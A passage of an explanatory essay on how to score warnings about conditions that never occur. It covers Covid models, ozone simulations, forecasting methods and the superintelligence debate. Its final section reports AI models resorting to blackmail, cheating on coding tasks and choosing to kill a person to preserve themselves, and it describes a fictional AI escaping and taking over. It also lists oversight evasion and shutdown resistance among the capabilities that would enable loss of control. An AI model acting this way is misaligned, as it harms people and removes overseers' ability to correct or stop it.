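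Howerton and colleagues think rerunning the models with the observed inputs might be a better test. That would remove the remaining gap between the closest scenario and reality. It might also show whether the Delta projections failed because of vaccine protection and behaviour or because of something else in the models.

### Half a million deaths

The closest scenario can still be very far from the one in a warning. On 16 March 2020, in *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London projected 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, given the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". They used a simulation in which individual people catch the virus at home, at school, at work and in the wider community.

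Most of the British figure comes from multiplying the population, the share infected and the death rate. In the simulation, each infected person infected 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic, which led to 81 per cent of the population catching the virus, and 0.9 per cent of those infected died. That gives 65 million × 0.81 × 0.009, or about 474,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues gave a range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent for the death rate, which would put the total between about 210,000 and 740,000.

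The condition, that neither the government nor the public would respond, never held. The government advised people to isolate and keep their distance on the day the report came out, and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. The condition was very unlikely even without government action. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that people would probably change their behaviour on their own, so 510,000 deaths was not their estimate of what would happen if the government did nothing. A colleague's report from the same month had separate scenarios for the two cases. According to Ferguson's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), one had no interventions and 464,000 deaths, and the other had a "non-directed response". The totals of 510,000 and 464,000 are similar, but they came from the same research centre, so one only weakly supports the other.

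More than 230,000 people died in the UK, according to the Inquiry's later report, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025). The model's figure of 510,000 was for a different condition, so the gap between the two doesn't show that the model exaggerated. It also doesn't show how many lives the government saved. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), a paper critical of the response, subtracts recorded deaths from half a million to get about 300,000 lives potentially saved, and argues that each year of life still cost far more than the health service would normally pay. But if people's own caution would have kept deaths to, say, 350,000, then everything else, including vaccines, prevented only 120,000.

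A fairer comparison uses the report's figures for strict policies, which were closer to what Britain did. Assuming each infected person initially infected 2.4 others, the model projected between 8,700 and 98,000 deaths over two years, depending on the measures and how quickly the government reimposed them. The real toll was much higher, so the model may have underestimated deaths under these policies. This is only a rough test, because the real count covers a longer period and includes Northern Ireland, new variants appeared, and the government didn't follow the report's rules for when to tighten and relax restrictions.

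Rice, Wynne and colleagues, physicists at Edinburgh, came closer to a proper re-run in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020). They ran Imperial's model independently with the data available in March 2020 and found that it would have forecast the following months well if it had assumed that each infected person initially infected about 3.5 others. The highest value in Report 9 was 2.6. In another statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson defended the report on a related point, saying that cases had doubled every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March and that this was within the range the report had explored.

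Changing the reproduction number from 2.4 to 3.5 is different from correcting the water level behind the dam, because how fast the virus spread was part of what the modellers were trying to estimate. They should lose marks for getting it wrong. But the error doesn't support the claim that the warning was exaggerated. In Report 9, projected deaths with no measures rise from 410,000 to 550,000 as the reproduction number goes from 2.0 to 2.6, so a higher value would have raised the projection.

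Another known error had no such effect. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) points out that the report's estimate that 30 per cent of hospital patients would need critical care was much too high. This error would inflate the projected demand for beds but hardly change the projected number of deaths, because the modellers had set the death rates in hospital to match an overall rate of 0.9 per cent.

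The same paper quotes Ferguson as saying that the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". Volunteers later rewrote it to professional standards, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Simulation model reveals new information on the spread of Covid-19*. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released files that reproduce the report's tables, and the files received a certificate from a code-checking scheme. This answers the suspicion that the numbers came from a programming accident, but reproducing the tables doesn't show that the model is right about an epidemic.

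In slides for a talk, critics Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) also point out that deaths and the number of patients in intensive care had both peaked by 10 April 2020, about a week earlier than policymakers had expected. This counts against whatever projections the policymakers had seen, but not clearly against Report 9, which had predicted that demand for critical care would peak about three weeks after strict measures began. That would be 6 April if the measures began with the government's advice and 13 April if they began with the lockdown, so the prediction's accuracy depends on when the condition was met.

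One of the model's stranger predictions has some outside support. In Report 9, isolating patients and their households and shielding the over-70s for a few months cut deaths by 49 per cent. Closing schools as well reduced the benefit to 29 per cent, because more people would lack immunity when a second wave came. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, which fitted a different model to data from 74 countries for 2020 to 2022, estimates that closures may have raised deaths in the UK by 7 per cent. This mildly supports how the Imperial model treats immunity, but provides very little evidence about whether its figure of 510,000 deaths was right.

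### The ozone layer without a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later largely ended their production, so nobody could observe what unregulated production would have done. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated that outcome with a model of the atmosphere's chemistry, winds and absorption of radiation. The model assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would grow by 3 per cent a year without regulation.

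In this "world avoided", the world loses 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet radiation has more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes in summer. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years.

The ozone model has better independent evidence behind it than Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths. Chemists had measured the relevant reactions in laboratories, and scientists had observed the severe Antarctic ozone hole. The reactions behind the projected tropical collapse already happen over Antarctica each year. The model uses known chemistry, but applies it in places and at concentrations where nobody has observed it. This makes the 2020 figure more trustworthy than the 2065 one, and the exact date of the tropical collapse less trustworthy than either.

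The assumption about production is weaker than the chemistry. Growth of 3 per cent a year multiplies annual production by about 12 between 1980 and 2065, while growth of 1 per cent would multiply it by only 2.3. As ozone disappeared and sunburn became more common, people would probably have bought fewer CFCs or demanded a ban. The simulation is good evidence that most of the ozone layer would have gone if production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, but much weaker evidence that it would have gone if governments hadn't signed the treaty. Report 9 has the same weakness because it left out people's reactions to mass deaths.

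The simulation also can't provide a score for Molina and Rowland, because Newman and colleagues had 35 more years of evidence. It supports the 1974 warning by showing that the danger was real, much as a later inspection might support the dam engineer, but it doesn't show whether the original estimate of the danger's size was good.

### When the model repeats the warning

Suppose the engineer and the critic each have a model of the dam, and both models give a 0.02 risk of failure if the owners leave it alone. The owners do so, and the dam stands for fifty years. Both models predicted this equally well, so it gives a neutral observer no reason to prefer either. If the engineer then simulates the raised dam and gets a risk of 0.3, the result only repeats the original warning. A re-run can help the observer choose between two models only if they made different predictions about something that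 actually happened.

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry stated in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* that "modelling shows" England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by July 2020 if the lockdown had come a week earlier. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that the figure came from Ferguson's own team. The academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the Inquiry had treated speculative modelling as historical fact.

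They were right that "shows" was too strong, but the estimate isn't absurd. UnHerd (2025) called the figure, 48 per cent of first-wave deaths, "simply not credible", citing a review that found lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3 per cent on average. But that average covers many countries and dates, and may not apply to a single week of fast growth. If infections were doubling every four days, a week's delay would multiply them by 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. Stopping the growth a week earlier would then have prevented up to 70 per cent of the deaths.

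The disagreement is over whether the lockdown stopped the growth or people had already slowed it themselves. A model that assumes the lockdown stopped it will always imply that an earlier one would have saved many lives. Testing that assumption requires evidence from outside the model, such as a comparison of countries that acted at different times. UnHerd cites a study in which countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. That is useful evidence, but countries may have acted early because they expected a worse epidemic, which would hide some of the benefit.

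Using several models helps only if their errors differ. The Scenario Modeling Hub's combined ranges were far more reliable than a typical team's because the teams disagreed and the Hub kept that disagreement in the result. But the combined projections still did poorly during the Delta wave, when the teams missed some of the same things.

Many warnings have no model behind them. If the engineer had said only that the dam would fail, nobody could recalculate the warning for a lower water level. A probability of 0.04 announced after the dam had stood would have little credibility. The engineer would do better to give a few probabilities of failure at the start: 0.3 with a full reservoir and no new spillway, 0.15 with a small spillway, and 0.04 with the reservoir half empty. These don't have to come from a computer model.

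## What can be scored in place of an outcome that will never be observed?

Even if nobody will ever observe the outcome, critics can immediately check whether several probabilities an engineer gave in advance are consistent with each other. They can also compare a forecast with those of other good forecasters. Researchers can test forecasters on simulated worlds that can be rerun with one thing changed.

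### Numbers that can't all be right

Suppose a forecaster gives condition X a probability of 0.2, catastrophe Y a probability of 0.9 if X occurs, and Y an overall probability of 0.05. Y is at least as likely as X and Y together, so P(Y) can't be lower than P(X) × P(Y|X) = 0.18. At least one of the three numbers must change, and a scorer can detect this inconsistency even if X never occurs.

A counterparty can take money from anyone willing to bet at those numbers, with three trades:

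- Buy from the forecaster, for 0.05, a ticket that pays 1 if the catastrophe happens.
- Sell the forecaster, for 0.9, a called-off bet that pays 1 if the catastrophe follows the condition.
- Sell the forecaster, for 0.18, nine tenths of a ticket that pays 1 if the condition occurs.

The forecaster then loses at least 0.13 whatever happens. The Brier score also penalizes inconsistency. The table adds up the penalties for all three forecasts, counting the conditional one only if X occurs, and compares the total with that of a consistent set.

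| What happens | Loss on the bets | Penalty for 0.2, 0.9 and 0.05 | Penalty for 0.15, 0.8 and 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition nor catastrophe | 0.13 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Catastrophe without the condition | 1.13 | 0.943 | 0.797 |
| Condition without the catastrophe | 0.13 | 1.453 | 1.377 |
| Both | 0.13 | 1.553 | 1.537 |

The consistent set does better in every row, so the forecaster has no reason to keep the original numbers. But other consistent sets also do better than the original in every row, and the table doesn't show which of them is most accurate.

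A critic who finds the inconsistency can still ask the forecaster which of the three probabilities to revise. If the condition's probability, P(X), stays at 0.2 and the overall risk, P(Y), stays at 0.05, then P(Y|X) must fall from 0.9 to 0.25 or less, which withdraws most of the warning. If P(Y|X) stays at 0.9 and P(Y) at 0.05, then P(X) can be at most 0.056. If P(X) and P(Y|X) both stay the same, P(Y) must rise to at least 0.18.

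Checking for consistency can't settle the argument about the dam, because the warner's numbers and the critic's are both consistent. The check also becomes weaker as the condition becomes less likely. If P(X) is 0.02, even someone certain that catastrophe would follow X only has to put the overall risk of catastrophe at 0.02 or more to be consistent.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

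If consistent people or models also tend to forecast well, consistency is some evidence about the quality of forecasts that nobody can score. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this on language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They asked each model logically related questions separately, then applied ten consistency checks to the answers. Their main measure of inconsistency was the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. The threshold for failing a check was roughly the inconsistency of giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6.

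OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check that P(X) × P(Y|X) equals P(X and Y) in 41 per cent of cases based on questions from forecasting platforms and 66 per cent of those based on news articles.

The researchers then compared the models' inconsistency with their Brier scores on questions about events after their training data ended. A correlation near 1 in the table means that the more inconsistent models were also less accurate.

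| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) × P(Y\|X) equals P(X and Y) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same check with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(Y) equals the weighted average of P(Y\|X) and P(Y\|not X) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check most relevant to conditional warnings was the best predictor on the platform questions. With ten checks and few models, one check was likely to predict well by luck, but the three-event version also did well on both sets of questions, so luck is a less likely explanation. General ability probably accounts for some of the link, since a more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores.

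Consistency is much less useful as a target than as a check. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted the answers of a small OpenAI model until they fitted together better. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything also passes several of the checks, although it would fail the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not the 0.5 it would give for both events happening. A human expert who sees all three questions together can simply calculate answers that fit. The check is therefore most informative when forecasters don't know which of their answers will be compared.

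Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so people can compare forecasters years before the answers are known.

### Predicting the other team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) replaces the missing outcome with other forecasters' judgement. The organiser recruits people with strong records, splits them into separate teams, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Anyone who expects the other team to research the question carefully has an incentive to do the same, because their best guess about the truth is usually also their best guess about that team's answer.

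This avoids several problems with scoring the outcome. The organiser pays whether or not the condition occurs, so the penalty for exaggerating doesn't shrink with P(X), and forecasters can't improve their scores by influencing the decision. The organiser can also ask the causal question directly. Karger and colleagues told forecasters to suppose that the government adopted a policy immediately and nothing else changed, so that nobody would treat a mask mandate as a sign that the epidemic was already bad.

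However, people can agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The researchers propose including at least one person whom everyone knows to be diligent, and they assume that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. The dam example casts doubt on that assumption, because the warner and the critic both did careful research and got 0.3 and 0.01.

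An expert with an unusual view also has a reason to hide it. In the researchers' model, forecasters care about both being right and winning the prize, and their best report is a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect the others to say. Suppose the engineer believes 0.3, expects the other team to say 0.05, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about being right. The engineer's best report is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075. The two goals don't conflict in the model itself, because the researchers assume that everyone's evidence is unbiased and that everyone expects the others to agree with them on average.

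Large teams help when the disagreement comes from a fact that few people know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 per cent. A larger team helps much less when the warner reads the same evidence as everyone else and draws a different conclusion.

### Accurate on the weather, wrong on the pandemic

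Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, measured by Brier score. Another could win the same prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. A control group could win the prizes only by random draw.

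On a scale where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the two scored groups could easily be due to chance. On a secondary measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 versus −0.61).

Rewarding agreement can motivate people about as well as rewarding accuracy, at least when they are trying to match a very good panel (the superforecasters' own median was −0.87). But for a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody has a forecasting record that would identify such a panel.

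In August 2020, the researchers applied the method to questions without answers. Two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted American Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021, then did so again under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to together save over 40,000 lives, and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people to save few. Later studies partly support the ranking, although several found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the most effective single policy.

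The forecasts of total deaths could be checked directly, and they were much too low.

| | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | Just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | About 110,000 | Just under 317,000 by 29 September |

If the other team's median for 2021 was also about 110,000, someone who correctly foresaw more than 300,000 deaths would have had a much worse reciprocal score than someone who repeated the consensus. The error shows that agreement between separate teams is weak evidence when both have the same data and similar assumptions. The policy ranking may still have been right, since forecasters can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still know which measures work best.

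Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15 per cent on average. That is a fairly small distortion, but these forecasters had no public position to defend.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes the method for risks to humanity's survival. People often disagree about how to interpret the evidence on such risks, and the method is most likely to reward a conventional answer when they do.

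### Letting the last forecast stand in for the outcome

Reciprocal scoring keeps the teams apart. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) instead describes a market in which people arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and state a probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast stands in for the outcome, and each earlier forecaster earns money for moving the probability towards it or loses money for moving it away.

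Suppose the probability that the dam would fail if raised stands at 0.1, and an engineer moves it to 0.2. If the final forecast is r, a stated probability p scores r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p). With r = 0.3, the engineer improves the score from −0.76 to −0.64 and earns about 0.13. With r = 0.05, the score falls from −0.22 to −0.29, and the engineer loses about 0.08.

The last forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth because the person making it has seen the most information. A forecaster might try to mislead later ones, but each of them adds independent evidence, so the effect of a lie should fade if enough of them follow. Too few follow a lie near the end, so the last few forecasters get a flat fee instead of being scored. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium. The market also pays nothing to people who all repeat the same number, because none of them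 improves on the previous forecast.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Everyone must be rational and indifferent to financial risk, and must know that the others are too. They must start from the same beliefs, so that they differ only because of their private evidence. Once the truth is known, one person's evidence must give no further information about another's. Srinivasan and colleagues note that the usual guarantees for ordinary prediction markets rest on much the same assumptions, but traders in an ordinary market eventually see a real outcome that can correct them.

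A dispute between a warner and a critic can break these assumptions. If both have read every inspection report and still give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01, they didn't start from the same beliefs. In a market full of stubborn warners and critics, payments would depend largely on whether a warner or a critic forecast last. And if everyone relies on one faulty report, the final forecast will contain the same fault, however many people contribute.

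### Running history again

IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, tested people on counterfactuals that do have answers. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that the programme was started because analysts routinely draw lessons from claims about what would have happened, but there was very little research on how accurate such claims are. Since nobody can rerun real history, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

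Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes a forecasting exercise that used Civilization V, a strategy game about building empires. The computer played against itself, and forecasters read a 57-page report on one game, in which the Inca were by far the strongest power after 500 turns. The forecasters had to say how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could make that change and rerun the game as often as they liked.

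Four teams competed in the first round. The control group was students training to be intelligence analysts. A team of superforecasters scored 0.6 standard deviations above the students. A team from the research company Raytheon BBN, which used members of the public who had passed aptitude tests, scored 0.37 above the students, and the fourth team did about as well as the students. The superforecasters also did best at predicting a simulated epidemic. Epidemiologists who tried the same task were "way off", according to Barbara Mellers, one of the superforecasters' researchers.

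These results suggest that some people are better than others at judging counterfactuals, and that a good track record on real events helps identify them. They are weaker evidence about which methods work, because the teams differed in their members as well as their methods. The superforecasters also had data from 50 other games, from which they could work out how often empires rise or fall, while someone warning about a new kind of disaster has no such data.

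Accuracy about actual outcomes may also be a poor guide to accuracy about counterfactual ones. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) compared ways of combining the forecasts of three-person teams in the Raytheon project. Giving more weight to members who had judged actual outcomes accurately made the counterfactual forecasts slightly worse than weighting everyone equally did. Including each member's earlier forecast as well as the final one helped most. All the differences were very small, so this is only weak evidence.

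### A thousand replays

Language models have since taken similar tests. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. They copied a saved game, changed one thing in one copy, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let both copies run. An expanded version by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on three simulations and replayed each situation 1,000 times.

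Running a simulation many times removes most of the luck from a score. If a simulated dam fails in 300 of 1,000 replays, a forecast of 0.3 has a squared error of zero against that failure rate, and a critic's forecast of 0.01 has an error of 0.29² = 0.084. A single real dam with the same chance of failure would survive 70% of the time, and the critic's forecast would then score better.

In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about the game's future and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction between 86 and 94 per cent of the time, but they misjudged how far to move. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than before. The models did better at forecasting an epidemic after a vaccination campaign, where all 23 that answered every question beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine.

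Every model also overestimated the probability of rare events in a city simulator based on SimCity. Events with an average probability of 1.5 per cent received average forecasts of 5 to 30 per cent, depending on the model. Years of real forecasts might not reveal this error, because the events would seldom happen.

### Does the skill carry over?

Don Moore, a psychologist who worked on an earlier superforecasting project but not on FOCUS, told Quartz he was sceptical. His research suggests that people who overcome overconfidence in one area may remain overconfident in another. The Covid forecasts support his caution. The people Karger and colleagues recruited had excelled in exercises such as FOCUS, but their forecast of Covid deaths for 2021 was barely a third of the number reported by that September.

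The evidence from language models is mixed. Model rankings in *ForecastBench-Sim* had correlations of 0.90 and 0.86 with two rankings based on real events, but only 0.37 with a third. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for general ability, the correlations fell to 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was clearly different from zero. The simulations may therefore only be identifying the most capable models. The real-event rankings also measure skill at ordinary forecasts, and nobody can compare simulated skill with skill at real counterfactuals, because the outcomes of real counterfactuals are never observed.

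Particular weaknesses may carry over more clearly from simulations to real events. In long-range Freeciv forecasts, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th-percentile estimates 56 per cent of the time, rather than the expected 25 per cent. When a similar set of models forecast historical American measles outbreaks 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded those estimates 82 per cent of the time. A simulation might therefore be more useful for finding a forecaster's habitual errors than for confirming that a particular warning is sound.

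### Three verdicts on one dam

The tests can give very different results for the same warning. Suppose the owners never raise the dam, other forecasters' median estimate of the risk if the dam had been raised is 0.02, and a simulator has generated a hundred similar dams.

| Test | Result for the warner (0.3) and the critic (0.01) | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Both pass | Whether each person's numbers fit together |
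| Agreement | Squared distances of 0.078 and 0.0001, so the critic wins | Who is closer to other forecasters |
| Simulated dams | Whoever is closer to the simulated failure rates wins | Who is better at similar questions |

Forecasts for the simulated dams give the most direct evidence of the warner's skill. If the warner gives these dams an average 30% chance of failing when raised and only 10% do, an observer has some reason to discount the warning about the real dam. But the simulator's designers choose what can make a dam fail. If they leave out the hidden cracks that worry the warner, the warner will look alarmist on every simulated dam but may still be right about the real one.

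## Can warnings about AI built without adequate alignment be scored?

Engineers can base a simulated dam on thousands of real ones. Nobody has built an AI system that outthinks all of humanity, so a warning about one can't be based on real examples. The warning is about alignment, which means giving an AI goals and behaviour that match what people want from it.

The best-known warning of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". On the book's website, in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, they add that they are "not exaggerating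 for effect".

So the warning has three conditions: somebody builds a superintelligence, they use roughly present techniques, and they have roughly the present understanding. The book defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task" (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). With present techniques, engineers train a system by running an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read those numbers to find out what it will do.

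The warning has no date and no stated probability. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also on the book's website, says the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, and calls the chance of death "very high". A score would depend heavily on the missing number. If someone built a superintelligence and people survived, a 0.9 forecast of death would get a logarithmic penalty of 2.3, and a 0.995 forecast would get 5.3.

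Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. If AI can kill Roose only when all three conditions hold, Yudkowsky must have put at least a 99.5 per cent chance both on the conditions holding and on AI killing Roose if they do.

### Which conditions hold in late 2026?

Even the people most worried about superintelligence write as though it doesn't exist yet. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who called the problem a "coal mine canary" that people had named in advance and compared the proof to a private company announcing a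 million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium is 90 per cent enriched, so on his account the condition, superintelligence, is close but not met.

Others put superintelligence months or years away. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) cites experts who think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

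The Riemann proof could also lead people to disagree about this condition. The book tells a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world, and Kraus notes that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time it finishes training. Sable can also steal a copy of itself and run it in secret, and a talent for mathematics doesn't imply those skills. But a critic could now say that an AI with Sable's ability exists and everyone is still alive. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers two possibilities, that the proof means superintelligence is terrifyingly close and that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

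The other two conditions describe how someone builds a superintelligence, so strictly they can't hold until one exists. A company that built one now would probably meet both. Claude is still a large language model, the kind of trained system the book describes. As for understanding, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that developers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

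### Two meanings of "adequate"

People often shorten the warning to something like "AI built without adequate alignment will kill everyone". "Adequate" is ambiguous here, as it was for the spillway. It can mean that the alignment turned out to be good enough for people to survive, or that the system passed a test everyone had agreed on beforehand.

| What happens after someone builds a superintelligence | If "adequate" means people survive | If "adequate" means passing an agreed test |
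|---|---|---|
| It fails the test and people survive | Warning void | Warning counts as wrong |
| It fails the test and everyone dies | Warning correct | Warning correct |
| It passes the test and people survive | Warning void | Warning void |
| It passes the test and everyone dies | Warning correct | Warning void, and the test was useless |

On the first reading, no result can count against the warner, and any result that counts in the warner's favour leaves nobody alive to record it, so nobody could ever score the warning.

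On the second reading, the warning can be wrong, because a superintelligence could fail the test and leave everyone unharmed. But a forecast of extinction can be scored only if people survive. The Brier penalty for giving extinction a probability of p is then always p², so a forecaster does best by reporting zero, whatever they believe. A scorable version of the warning therefore needs to predict an outcome that leaves some people alive to judge it.

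The table's last row is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. They argue that engineers can test alignment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that it then has to work the first time on a system that could. They would still worry about a superintelligence that had passed every available test. The book's wording doesn't mention adequacy, so its warning would still apply to a system that had passed. In that respect, it is easier to test than the short version.

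But "anything remotely like current techniques" is similarly open to reinterpretation. If someone builds a superintelligence and nothing terrible happens, a defender could say that the techniques had changed too much for the warning to apply. To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Soares could specify now which changes would make the warning inapplicable. For example, they could agree that any system whose behaviour comes mainly from automatic training uses current techniques. To define present understanding, they could list what researchers cannot yet do, such as predict from a model's parameters alone whether it will lie in a given situation.

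### The charge that nothing could refute the warning

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue more broadly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should have implications for existing AI systems. If it makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems", they consider it "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and their essay responds to critics who say that such work will destroy the world.

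Barnett and colleagues then argue that the existing evidence points the other way, since millions of people use AI every day and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's real goals, because its developers trained it to act that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should take that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

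Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems. Their online material lists six cases, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and several models that, in a hypothetical scenario, chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. They say one would expect these cases if training produces "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are very human, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better.

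This criticism is in some tension with itself, because if friendly chatbots and human-like misbehaviour count against the theory, then the theory has consequences that people can check. The underlying complaint seems to be that its defenders don't lower their confidence when those checks go badly. That would be a fault in the defenders, like that of the experts in Tetlock's study who were nearly as sure of themselves after a failed forecast as others were after a successful one.

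Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee either language models or how easy it would be to make AI at today's level behave in a friendly way, and of claiming afterwards that their theory had always allowed for both. They leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had always been vague, and say the result is the same. The difference matters for scoring, though, because a forecaster who reinterprets a failed forecast should get a bad score for it, whereas a claim that was always vague can't be scored. The essay doesn't quote any earlier forecast that failed, so it can't settle which happened.

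Friendly behaviour is probably weak evidence either way. Suppose the warner had said in advance that a weak AI had a 0.9 probability of seeming friendly in a given test, and the critic had said 0.99. Friendly behaviour would then favour the critic by only 1.1 to 1, while hostile behaviour would favour the warner by 10 to 1. Neither side has published such numbers, so each can read the same record as support. The words "alien" and "human" don't help, since nobody defined them before looking at the cases. It would be more informative for both sides to forecast how often the next model will resist shutdown in a specified test, and how far that rate will fall after the developers try to fix the behaviour.

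### What defenders of the warning can reply

A first reply is that the warning hasn't been tested, because nobody has built a superintelligence. This is correct, and it fully answers anyone who says that the warning must be wrong because people are still here. If the condition certainly hasn't occurred, both sides expected survival, so survival isn't evidence for either. But Barnett and colleagues weren't relying on survival alone. They were also asking about the steps before the catastrophe, such as what motives training produces, and those can be studied in the many trained systems that already exist. The reply will also stop working once a superintelligence exists, provided that people can agree that it does.

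Defenders can also point out that the optimistic view is no easier to prove false. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some situations but not others, much as Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. During this period, they say, developers will notice problems and correct them. Almost any accident short of extinction would fit that account, because developers could call it a problem they had noticed and were now correcting. Axios reports recent examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Warners and optimists will each fit these examples to their own view, either as early signs of disaster or as problems to be expected in the middle period.

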